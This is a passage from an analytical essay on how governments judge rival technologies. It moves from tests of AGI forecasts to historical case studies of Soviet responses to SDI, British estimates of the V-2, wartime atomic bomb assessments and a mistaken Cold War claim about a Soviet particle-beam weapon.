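The doubter in the example is reasonable only if he distrusted tests before he saw the score. If he had spent 2025 citing low scores as proof that AGI was far away, and found flaws in the tests only when the scores rose, he would be changing his standard to protect his belief. Believers also change the standard if they compare the 0.5 per cent scored on ARC-AGI-3 in March with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent, which it achieved with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath is different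 because Epoch disclosed that it had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems and published the new set before GPT-6 Astra was tested on it.

Cases are harder when they concern what AI has changed rather than what it can do. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that AGI "is certainly here" and yet "the world remains much the same". If he is right, Ding, who has always focused on how technology spreads, would have predicted this correctly. A doubter who had relied on the models' weaknesses would be switching to a new argument, and should admit it.

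The best protection is to say early which observation would settle the question. Anthropic did this in its safety policy, promising to treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" if its models were improving twice as fast as at the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already crossed this line. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Either reading is defensible, because the best estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times and the range starts at 1.5. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis.

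Other tests have specific dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will clearly have proved false by the middle of 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed if nobody deliberately slows down and there is still no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

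Sceptics have mostly named quantities instead of dates. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent per index point is the clearest, and they list the data that laboratories could publish to measure it, such as how much of their computing power goes to AI that does research. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, though it forecasts AGI fairly soon, predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027 once training by trial and error took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's tasks are now too short to show whether growth has slowed.

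Most of these tests depend on figures that only the companies have. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of renting computing power as well as test scores and revenue. If algorithms were improving much faster than factories could supply chips, each chip would do more valuable work and should cost more to rent. The companies can't withhold rental prices, but these are only a rough guide because export controls or electricity shortages can also raise them.

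## Soviet estimates of the Strategic Defense Initiative

Soviet estimates of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) are easier to judge than today's estimates of the threat from AGI, since nobody can yet say which of those are right. President Reagan proposed SDI in 1983 to defend against nuclear missiles with weapons nobody had built. Soviet scientists soon concluded that the most exotic of these weapons were many years away, yet their government treated SDI as a grave threat. Soviet leaders became more confident after their engineers found cheap ways to defeat a shield.

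### What Reagan proposed

Reagan announced the plan on 23 March 1983, asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme, soon nicknamed Star Wars, formally began in January 1984, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative*. By then the Fletcher study, by a group of experts, had drawn up a five-year, $25 billion research plan to help the government decide whether to deploy anything.

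Gerold Yonas, who led the Fletcher study's panel on beam weapons and became SDI's first chief scientist, describes the state of the science in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The panel considered chemical lasers in orbit, particle beams and large ground-based lasers, all of which needed many advances. The most disputed idea was the X-ray laser, which would channel the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams. The physicist Edward Teller championed it, but Reagan's own science adviser, Jay Keyworth, later called it "a pack of lies". Yonas told Secretary of State George Shultz in 1985 that he could not promise the research would succeed, while Reagan spoke as if a shield were only a few years away.

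Supporters thought the shield could be imperfect and still worthwhile. A 1980s paper published online by the Nautilus Institute (2012) gives their argument that three or four layers, each 80 per cent effective, would let through 1 per cent of warheads or less. Each layer would let through a fifth of the warheads that reached it, so if the layers failed independently, three would let through 0.8 per cent and four would let through 0.16 per cent. But layers that shared sensors would fail together if the Soviet Union found a way to blind those sensors. If each of three layers stopped only half the warheads, an eighth would get through. Critics expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm any shield by building more weapons.

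### A sceptical verdict in Moscow

Within days of the speech, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. His government was slower to study the plan. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from official documents and notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could link none of them to SDI.

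The commission asked a panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The panel, which included scientists, officers and people from the defence industry, concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. It could draw on experience with Terra-3, a missile-defence laser that the Soviet Union cancelled in 1978 after years of work because it could not destroy warheads. Velikhov and his colleagues also ran a public study group that worked closely with American scientists. Podvig thinks the panel and the study group almost certainly reached very similar conclusions.

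The feasibility belief in the AGI formula corresponds here to the probability that the Americans could build a working shield within the period assessed. The Velikhov commission's verdict implied that this probability was low over the ten years from 1984. The verdict was much less reassuring over twenty years, because a prototype might appear in 2000 and a weapon soon after. It also covered only beam weapons, whereas SDI included small interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them, and these might be ready earlier.

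### Two large programmes all the same

On 15 July 1985 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved research on a Soviet missile defense with layers on the ground and in space. They wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it, but did not commit to deploying it.

The Ministry of Radio Industry ran D-20, the programme for ground-based defences. Its main project was the A-135 system around Moscow. D-20 also included Sambo, a system for defending missile silos that seems to have used metal rods to destroy incoming warheads. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which was responsible for missiles and spacecraft, ran SK-1000, which included Skif, an orbiting laser for attacking satellites; Kamin, a plan for space mines; and research on beam weapons that could shoot down missiles.

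Few of these projects were new. The government had started Skif in 1976 and approved A-135 in 1978. SK-1000 also covered almost every satellite and launcher the Soviet Union was working on, including the Mir space station, probably because the ministry hoped this would make their funding more secure. An analyst who treated all of SK-1000 as a response to SDI would have greatly overestimated the effect of Reagan's speech on Soviet programs.

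Soviet officials said publicly in December 1985 that their country did not plan its own "Star Wars" research (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*), although the Soviet leadership had approved the D-20 and SK-1000 programs five months earlier. That same week, two Soviet military writers suggested possible responses to SDI, including space mines, which Kamin was already meant to develop.

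Podvig finds little sign that the ministries saw the July decision as a hedge, though it can be defended as one. If a working American shield would have been disastrous, even a 5 per cent chance of one could have justified research, just as a small probability of a rival's AGI can justify closer monitoring. Political and military leaders worried that new defences would make nuclear war more likely, but their worry had almost no influence on a programme that the defence industry had designed for itself.

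### Why doubt did not bring calm

A shield that was useless against an all-out attack could still help a country that attacked first. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and the shield stopped 80 per cent. In an all-out Soviet attack, 2,000 would get through, enough to destroy the United States. If the Americans struck first and destroyed 9,000 on the ground, only 200 of the remaining 1,000 would get through. These numbers are invented, but Soviet planners reasoned this way, and American intelligence applied the same logic to Soviet defences in 1983. So even if the scientists were right that Reagan's perfect shield was a fantasy, the main military worry remained.

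The defence industry also had reasons to take SDI seriously. Podvig describes it as quite enthusiastic about Reagan's plan, because the plan helped it promote its own projects. M.I. Gerasev, a Soviet specialist on the United States, remembered "zealots" who rushed in with proposals and expected a lot of money. The sceptical reports did not stop them, and even recommended more research on beam weapons. Until the arms talks revived, the politicians and officers who disliked missile defence had no strong alternative to offer.

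The advice that reached Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, was more alarming than the Velikhov commission's conclusions. Yonas quotes briefings in which Gorbachev was told that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defence, and that the Americans wanted a system that would let through at most 0.1 per cent of missiles. Velikhov recalled in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts were sure the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990, ten years before his own commission expected even a prototype beam weapon. Yonas suggests that false technical information planted by the CIA may have caused some of the panic, but he offers no direct evidence.

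Another explanation is that fear mattered more than the industry's interests. Soviet officials avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons", meaning orbital weapons that could hit ground targets as well as missiles in flight. A Soviet scientists' study group warned in 1983 that a space-based system could be used for a first strike. Gorbachev made the same point in a letter to Reagan in June 1985, arguing that lasers could strike almost instantly. The military had particular reason to fear this because its planners had long worried about surprise attack.

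The idea that SDI could be used to attack targets on the ground had some technical basis. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set fire to a city within minutes. In March 1986 a group of physicists from the US National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that laser attacks on ground targets were technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. They thought lasers could damage parked aircraft or blind people over a wide area, but would do little to missile silos. The Americans concluded that nobody would bother to use SDI in this way, and Reagan assured Gorbachev that he had no intention of doing so.

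Gorbachev didn't accept the assurance. He had told Reagan in the 1985 letter that each side judges a weapon "by its capabilities", because neither could rely on the other's good intentions. Someone who reasons like this can see a serious threat in a capability that its owner considers pointless, and cannot learn much from the owner's promises, however sincere.

Soviet faith in American ingenuity further weakened the scientists' verdict. The CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, a secret paper from November 1987, reported Soviet fears that the United States might "leapfrog" the usual stages of development and deploy a system before testing it. In 1985, Soviet negotiators had cited the atomic bomb as an example, claiming that the Americans destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with prototypes. Anyone who believed this and expected prototypes around 2000 would also expect the danger to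 start then. Some Soviet officials feared that the United States would deploy interceptors much sooner, within about two years.

In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He added that they couldn't ignore the programme but should get over their obsession with it. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, later wrote that if the Americans had oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it". An adviser could make the same mistake about AI by dismissing most of what a rival's AI laboratories claim but still planning as if it were true.

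In *NMD test fails!* (2000), an online newsgroup post, Allen Thomson recalls helping to draft the CIA's 20-page assessment *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). He says he and his colleagues wondered why the Soviets were so worried about a programme that might take decades. He wrote some placeholder sentences saying that new weapons would put more pressure on the Soviet economy, then asked the economists for something better. None of them would commit themselves, he says, and the placeholders became the agreed judgment of the American agencies. The post is an informal recollection written 17 years later, but if it is accurate, readers of the assessment could not have distinguished the placeholders from researched conclusions.

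### Laboratory or goodbye

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the Americans confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Shultz, who was there, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already had successful SDI technology. If so, Gorbachev had rejected the view of Velikhov, who accompanied him to his meetings with Reagan.

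Podvig (2013) gives a reason other than fear of SDI for Gorbachev's demand to limit it. Soviet industry was telling him that he could not agree to any nuclear reductions while SDI continued, and limits on the American programme would have helped him to restrain his own. Yonas, who draws on Podvig, guesses more specifically that Gorbachev was worried about the coming launch of Skif-DM, a Soviet laser test spacecraft, which could have started a race in space that he couldn't stop. Both explanations are hard to separate from fear of SDI itself, since Gorbachev might have wanted to stop both programmes.

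Two days after the summit, the Soviet Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. The Defence Council received the results in July 1987. One programme, Protivodeystviye, dealt mostly with making missiles harder to stop, and the leadership approved it on 8 August. The other, Kontseptsiya-R, was meant to attack the satellites the shield would depend on.

Engineers could shorten the boost phase, the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning and it is easiest to see. They could coat the missile in heat-absorbing material and rotate it so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. Decoys would hide the warheads later in flight. The most elaborate idea was a "modular missile", in which a heavy SS-18 would carry eight second stages. Once they separated, the defence would have to hit eight targets instead of one.

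Most of these projects used proven technology, and they were cheap. Soviet estimates in the Kataev papers put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 per cent of that of D-20 and less than 1 per cent of that of SK-1000. Podvig's 2013 statement puts the cost of technical countermeasures at no more than 5 per cent of that of the Soviet SDI-like programme. The figures may cover different projects, and the SK-1000 total was high partly because it included launchers the Soviet Union would have built anyway. Even if the estimates were ten times too low, the countermeasures against satellites would have cost less than either D-20 or SK-1000.

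The Soviet Union deployed none of the Protivodeystviye measures. They were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet planners could add them to the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. That was early enough only if the United States could not deploy a good shield first, so the scientists' doubts about beam weapons still mattered.

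### The launch of Skif-DM

Skif-DM shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. The July 1985 decision moved its launch up to 1986, even though the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. By late 1986 it carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets to release and track in orbit. After Reykjavik, the tracking tests would have undermined Gorbachev's campaign against weapons in space, and the officials in charge cancelled them in February 1987.

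According to Yonas, Gorbachev flew to the launch site and told the crew that there would be no launch. He changed his mind after a briefing by Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the defence industry, and the Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked well, but a software error in the guidance system of the Skif-DM spacecraft sent it into the Pacific. By September all work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped.

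By May, the Soviet leaders who had approved Skif-DM in 1985 saw it as an obstacle to arms control, but a foreign analyst who learned of it that month would have had good evidence of a Soviet race for space weapons. Large technical projects take years, so a launch can be better evidence of what a government believed when it ordered the project than of what it believes now. The same caution applies to a Chinese data centre that comes into service in 2028.

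### What made Soviet leaders more confident

The formula helps to explain the change in 1987. In an invented example, one Soviet planner sees a 5 per cent chance that the Americans will have a working shield within the period, and another sees a 60 per cent chance. Both think that such a shield would have a 40 per cent chance of giving the United States a decisive advantage if the Soviet Union did nothing. Leaving aside the small risk without a shield, they put the overall risk of a decisive American advantage at 2 and 24 per cent. If countermeasures cut the 40 per cent chance to 4 per cent, their estimates fall to 0.2 and 2.4 per cent. The second planner's estimate is then close to the first planner's original one, although neither has changed their mind about whether the shield would work.

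The main lesson of Podvig's study for threat estimates is that Soviet confidence rose as countermeasures reduced the harm SDI could do if it worked. Soviet judgments of its feasibility changed less, because the Velikhov commission had already been sceptical, but they did shift somewhat as specialists learned more about SDI and the limits of their own defences. By 1987 the military's specifications for a Soviet shield demanded technically unrealistic performance.

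The scientists' judgment that beam weapons were unlikely before 2000 left Gorbachev open to the charge that he was gambling with the country's safety. The engineers' countermeasures let him reply that the country would be safe even if the scientists were wrong.

### 1987 or 1989

Podvig dates the decisive change to 1987. He argues that the Soviet leadership could pursue arms reductions because detailed countermeasures were available by that summer, and that it effectively dropped the issue of SDI at the Washington summit in December. Gorbachev told Reagan at the summit to go ahead and deploy the system if he wanted to, but that he thought it was a waste of money and would not work.

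Historians who stress the fear of space-strike weapons think Soviet concern lasted until 1989. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Gorbachev still objected that SDI could lead to weapons able to hit the earth. Soviet negotiators kept making cuts in long-range nuclear weapons conditional on limits on SDI, as the CIA had predicted in November 1987. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped this condition only in September 1989, without the approval of the agency heads who usually settled Soviet positions on arms control.

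The dates partly measure different things, since Podvig is mainly describing when leaders had good reason to feel safe, and the later date is when the government stopped making demands. Negotiators may keep making a demand after it has become mere leverage. According to the CIA, a Soviet diplomat had already called SDI an empty issue in the spring of 1987. But that October the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, argued that if each side cut its arsenal to 6,000 warheads, the United States could in theory build an effective shield. He had a point, because one way to counter a shield was to overwhelm it with warheads, and the arms cuts that Gorbachev wanted would make that harder.

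Fear of strikes from space would also help explain why concern lasted. Rotating a missile does not protect a city from a laser. The anti-satellite weapons in Kontseptsiya-R would have helped, but they were not ready in 1987. By 1989 the Americans were moving from beam weapons to small interceptors, which could not attack targets on the ground. On this account, the concern ended partly because the American programme had changed.

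Historians also disagree about the influence of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and spent almost seven years in internal exile. In February 1987, two months after his release, he criticised SDI in front of Gorbachev and said the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on it. A few weeks later Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI. The writer Frances FitzGerald and others have credited Sakharov with dispelling the Soviet fear of SDI.

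The order of events makes it doubtful that Sakharov's speech ended Soviet fear of SDI. Gorbachev had questioned that fear in March 1986, and the Politburo had asked for countermeasures that October, both while Sakharov was still in exile. In Podvig's account, Sakharov plays no part in the change. Historians who date the end of the concern to 1989 call the story a myth, because Soviet opposition to SDI continued long after the speech. Sakharov may have made an unpopular decision easier to defend.

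Podvig's explanation also has a timing problem, because Gorbachev separated the talks about five months before the Defence Council received the finished plan for countermeasures. The leadership may have known enough when he did this, since a January 1987 memorandum in the Kataev papers had assessed the future of Soviet missile forces. Separating the talks was also less risky than agreeing to cut the long-range missiles that would have to get through a shield, so it required less confidence.

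### How far the analogy with AGI holds

SDI was more public than frontier AI is. Congress debated its budget, American scientists argued over its weapons in print, and Soviet scientists could discuss it with the Americans. Chinese analysts can study the models that American companies release, but not the companies' unreleased models or most of the evidence that METR collected inside Anthropic. SDI's openness was of limited help to Soviet leaders, because Reagan's exaggerations were as public as the scientists' objections. The leaders still needed advisers who could tell them which claims to believe, and those advisers had to compete with people who wanted contracts.

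The physics of SDI was also easier to calculate than the prospects of AGI. For example, a laser beam spreads as it travels, and a standard approximation gives the smallest spot it can make:

Width of spot ≈ wavelength × distance ÷ width of mirror

A laser with a wavelength of three millionths of a metre and a mirror ten metres wide makes a spot about 30 centimetres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Dividing the laser's power by the area of the spot shows how fast it can heat a missile. If a coating triples the heat the missile can survive, the Americans need three times the power or three times as long. Soviet and American scientists could do this calculation and get the same answer even if they distrusted each other's governments.

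Analysts have no such formula for how much computing power AGI requires. Scaling laws predict how much better a model will do at the tasks used to measure it, but not when it will be able to replace an entire research staff. Other parts of SDI were more like AGI in this respect. Yonas thinks building trustworthy hardware and software to manage a shield would have been one of the hardest problems, and nobody could derive a solution from the laws of physics. Analysts of both SDI and AGI have had to guess at the behavior of complicated systems that had never been tested under real conditions.

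Soviet writers described some countermeasures to SDI in newspapers in 1985, and a few of the projects dated from 1984 or before. Their effectiveness was disputed. *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (1985), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reported that SDI's backers thought opponents greatly exaggerated how well the countermeasures would work. But both sides were arguing about a particular system that had to stop particular missiles, so engineers knew what they had to defeat.

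A government can do something similar for some of the harms that a rival's AGI might cause. Early software repairs and Fearon's measures for protecting nuclear forces reduce the danger whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, so an adviser who doubts that AGI is near could still support the cheaper ones. These measures offer much less protection against an economy that grows many times faster than its rivals, or against methods of persuasion that nobody has yet imagined.

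The Soviet Union also had time to wait for the next generation of missiles, because a shield would have taken years to build and launch and could not have designed a better version of itself. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would object that a rival's AGI might find a way around a countermeasure before anyone could deploy it. The SDI case does not resolve that objection. SDI's failure to produce a working shield also does not show that AGI will fail, since the United States did build the atomic bomb that Soviet negotiators kept mentioning.

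## Three earlier cases: the V-2, the atomic bomb and Soviet beam weapons

Soviet scientists were broadly right about how far off SDI's beam weapons were. Experts did worse in three earlier disputes about a rival's technology. In 1943 senior British advisers doubted a German rocket that had already flown. At about the same time, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, while Japanese physicists told their navy that nobody would build one before the war ended. In the 1970s the head of US Air Force intelligence thought a Soviet site was for a beam weapon, when it was actually for testing nuclear rocket engines.

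### A rocket that seemed too heavy to be real

By the spring of 1943 Britain had several kinds of evidence that Germany was developing a long-range rocket, later known as the V-2. In November 1939 an anonymous letter to the British naval attaché in Oslo had mentioned rockets and a test station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Agents reported rocket trials in the area from late 1942. In March 1943 hidden microphones picked up one captured German general mentioning the rocket to another, according to Walker's (1967) review of *The Mare's Nest*.

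Nobody in London knew what fuel the rocket used. British experts had paid little attention to liquid fuels, and most assumed that the Germans would use cordite, a solid propellant. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, notes that the army's first paper on the rocket, in April 1943, seems to have rested on this assumption without stating it.

In June, aerial photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that seemed to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. A cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres. Packed with cordite, at about 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, it would weigh roughly 66 tonnes. The experts estimated 60 to 100 tons that month, though they may have calculated differently. The real rocket weighed nearly 13 tons. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and its nine tons of propellant filled only about nine cubic metres.

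The Defence Committee discussed the rocket on 29 June. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, could not believe that the Germans would put so much work into such an unwieldy weapon. He suspected a hoax to hide something else, possibly a flying bomb, and pointed out that the Germans had left the supposed rockets in the open without camouflage. The Germans were indeed also developing a flying bomb, the V-1.

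Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, replied that a hoax would be absurd because it would invite the British to bomb Peenemünde, a valuable research station. R. V. Jones, the physicist responsible for scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, agreed. In *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones (1947) recalled that he was convinced by a circular about petrol coupons, which a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to the experimental stations. The circular apparently listed the stations in order of importance, and it put Peenemünde above others that Jones knew to be important. The clerk could hardly have expected the British to read it, so it was unlikely to be part of a hoax.

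Jones had no better idea than Cherwell of how the rocket worked. His report of 26 June, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), put its weight at 40 to 80 tons. But he judged whether the Germans had built it without first working out how. Cherwell doubted that the rocket existed because he couldn't see how they could have built one as enormous as the cordite assumption implied. Walker offers another explanation, that Cherwell was jealous of Sandys. This comes from the book under review, by David Irving, whom a British judge later found to have distorted historical evidence in other work. Jealousy may have played a part, but others at the time shared Cherwell's technical doubts.

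The committee sided with Sandys, and the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde on 17 August. The British corrected their mistake about the fuel largely by luck. That summer Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at an oil company, learned on a visit to the United States how a pump could force liquid fuel into a rocket's combustion chamber. Within days of his return he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten of 11 British specialists then agreed that such a rocket could carry at least a one-ton warhead for 200 miles.

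Even this didn't correct the weight estimate. Cherwell, still assuming a sixty-ton rocket, predicted in October that it would turn out to be a "mare's nest", and the search for giant mortars to launch it continued. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, describes how Polish agents and the wreck of a rocket that landed in Sweden helped Jones reach the right figures in August 1944, about 12 tons for the rocket and one ton for the warhead. The first V-2 to hit Britain killed three people in west London on 8 September.

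The British could have found the mistake sooner by writing the assumed fuel beside every estimate of weight and then redoing the estimate with another fuel. Sandys (1943) stated his assumption in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, where he prefaced an estimate of range with the words "Assuming that the Germans have developed a new fuel". Liquid fuel was a known alternative, since the American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and a prisoner had told the British that the German rocket burned alcohol.

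The mistaken assumption about fuel that led sceptics to underestimate the probability of the rocket also led believers to overestimate the harm it would do. Officials calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and that one rocket an hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000. The real warhead was a tenth of that size. In his despatch in The Gazette, Air Marshal Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, attributed the weapon's poor results to its inaccuracy and the small number that the Germans fired.

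### Three countries judge the atomic bomb

The discovery of nuclear fission in Germany, announced shortly before the war, alarmed American scientists. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Germany seemed to be ahead and to have the science and industry to build a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, wrote that if the Germans "know what we know", they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

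The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and was reasoning from what he would have done in the Germans' place. Compton was right about what they knew, since German physicists had seen the same possibilities at the same time, but they thought the work harder and riskier. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the head of the German project, that same month told a delegation seeking new weapons for the armaments minister, Albert Speer, about his doubts. Germany gave up the idea of a bomb just as the United States was moving from research to production. The Germans thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

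Wellerstein considers the American fear of a German bomb reasonable up to 1942, because the two countries were then in similar positions. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had decided that the German project was making no real progress. It could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for a serious bomb project, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat this as final. In November 1944 the scientific leader of an Allied mission searching captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

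Groves set a very low threshold for action, which is easy to defend with Hitler as the rival. But no search could have satisfied him while Germany was still fighting. He also had a stake in what the search found, since a possible German bomb could justify almost anything he wanted his project to do. Compton's fears were apparently sincere, but they were also convenient, because he wanted more money and speed.

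Compton could have tested his assumption by asking separately whether the Germans understood the physics, whether they thought a bomb worth the cost, and whether anyone had seen them building the plants. He had good grounds only for the first. The third became easier to answer as the Manhattan Project grew and its managers learned how large such an effort had to be. When Robert Furman, the project's chief of foreign intelligence, inspected Japanese laboratories after the war, he reasoned that a 40,000-square-foot warehouse could not hold a serious bomb project, since the American plant at Oak Ridge covered a million square feet.

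Furman's test would have failed if a rival had found a much easier method. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the American bomb, never ruled out the Germans finding a way to enrich uranium.

The Japanese navy made the opposite mistake about the Americans. Between July 1942 and March 1943 it convened a committee under Captain Yoji Ito to judge whether a bomb was feasible. Its members included Yoshio Nishina, who had studied with Niels Bohr and built the first cyclotron (a kind of particle accelerator) outside the United States. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) reports that the committee thought the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war, and that Japan would need ten years. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945,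 29 months after the committee's last meeting.

Ten years was a fair estimate for Japan, which had little uranium and gave the work a low priority. The navy's own research project, in Kyoto, started with less than $80,000. The physicists probably underestimated what a much richer country could do by building several kinds of uranium plant at once. They could have checked by asking how much of the ten years was due to the physics and how much to Japan's shortages, because only the physics would slow the Americans equally. A better estimate might not have changed much, since Japan had no way to stop the Manhattan Project.

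### Keegan's beam

Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, followed Soviet work on beam weapons from 1973. He believed that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon, which would fire a stream of atomic particles at a missile. The work, he thought, was taking place at a guarded site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. He failed to convince other agencies, retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. That May, Robinson's *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, in the trade journal Aviation Week, reported that the Soviet Union was developing a particle beam to destroy American warheads. An accompanying editorial said that the Soviet Union might soon be able to neutralise the whole American missile force.

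In *The Death-Beam Gap*, Pike (1992) used the findings of a Western visit in September 1992 to show that the Soviet Union had been testing nuclear rocket engines at the site Keegan had been looking at. These engines pump liquid hydrogen through a hot reactor and expel the heated gas to produce thrust.

| What American intelligence saw | How Keegan's side explained it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
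| A building 700 feet long with walls ten feet thick | It housed a particle accelerator | A hall serving three test reactors |
| Huge steel spheres buried in granite | They stored energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Rail cars of liquid hydrogen | The hydrogen cooled pumps for the beam tubes | Deliveries for the tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | They tracked the beam | Monitors for radiation from the reactors |
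| Large hydrogen flames | They came from tests of the beam | Exhaust from reactor tests |

President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA publicly rejected the claim. Their replies, as Pike quotes them, concern the evidence for a Soviet breakthrough more than whether such a weapon was physically possible. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought Keegan's case depended on too many worst-case assumptions, even though he had sat on Team B, the outside panel whose 1976 review took an alarming view of Soviet strategy.

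Graham's objection is strong because the beam theory needed a separate guess for each clue, but the doubters had no better explanation. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested nuclear rockets. The United States had closed its own nuclear rocket programme, Moscow had not announced one, and nobody could see a use for such rockets. The CIA later recorded that the Soviet Union had worked on nuclear rocket reactors for more than 30 years and made slow progress.

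An invented example shows how much omitting one explanation can change an estimate. Suppose an analyst gives the beam a prior of 1 per cent and considers each of the five clues three times as likely at a beam site as at an ordinary research site. If the clues are independent, together they are 243 times as likely at a beam site, and her belief in the beam rises to 71 per cent. If she also gives a nuclear rocket site a prior of 1 per cent, and considers each clue ten times as likely there as at an ordinary site, the same photographs leave her belief in the beam at about 0.2 per cent.

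American analysts had a chance to notice this. They first thought the rings of sensors were meant to track clouds of hydrogen, which was nearly right. Some then decided that the layout was too precise for that and must be for tracking a beam. If they had kept the first explanation, they would have had to ask what was releasing so much hydrogen.

Pike notes that the Soviet Union did use one of the site's reactors to test ideas for lasers, and that American reports of more than half a dozen tests around 1976 don't fit the dates that Soviet sources gave. He still ranks Keegan's mistake among the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. That seems harsh on the agencies, since most of them didn't believe Keegan. Even so, Pike credits the uproar with expanding American work on directed-energy weapons, including a laser project that began in 1978 and later became part of SDI.

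### Assuming that the rival will take the same path

Jones later sorted the problems of scientific intelligence by whether each side had made a technology work. He was most interested in the case in which only the enemy succeeds. In a passage Walker quotes, he wrote that it is then hard to overcome the prejudice that anything one's own side has not done is "impossible or foolish". Cherwell's doubts about the V-2 and the Japanese committee's judgment of the Americans both fit this description. Compton's fear belongs to the opposite case, in which only one's own side is succeeding and it is almost impossible to prove that the enemy isn't.

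Jones thought that a technology neither side could make work presented no problem for intelligence. Clark, in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970s article in the CIA's professional journal, called this the most frustrating case. With no results at home to show what is practical, advocates can revise their theory whenever an analyst disproves part of it. Clark's example was an official's idea that the Soviet Union might be putting missile-killing lasers into orbit. CIA analysts spent a good deal of time concluding that it was not, and Clark expected such ideas to keep returning. Keegan's claim became public a few years later.

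Compton and the Japanese physicists made much the same mistake, although Compton feared too much and the physicists too little. Compton assumed that the Germans would make the choices he would make, and the Japanese assumed that the Americans would run into the obstacles they had met themselves. Keegan's case fits less neatly, because the United States had no beam weapon for him to project onto the Soviet Union. Americans instead failed to imagine that the Soviet Union would continue with an engine the United States had abandoned.

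Jones concluded that an expert is a source, like an agent or a photograph, and should not make the final judgment. In 1940 a leading authority on radio waves told the government that German bombers could not be navigating by a beam Jones had identified, because it would not bend far enough around the earth, but a search aircraft then found the beam. Similarly, according to Clark, American missile engineers delayed a correct estimate of a Soviet missile for years by insisting that it must follow American design practice.

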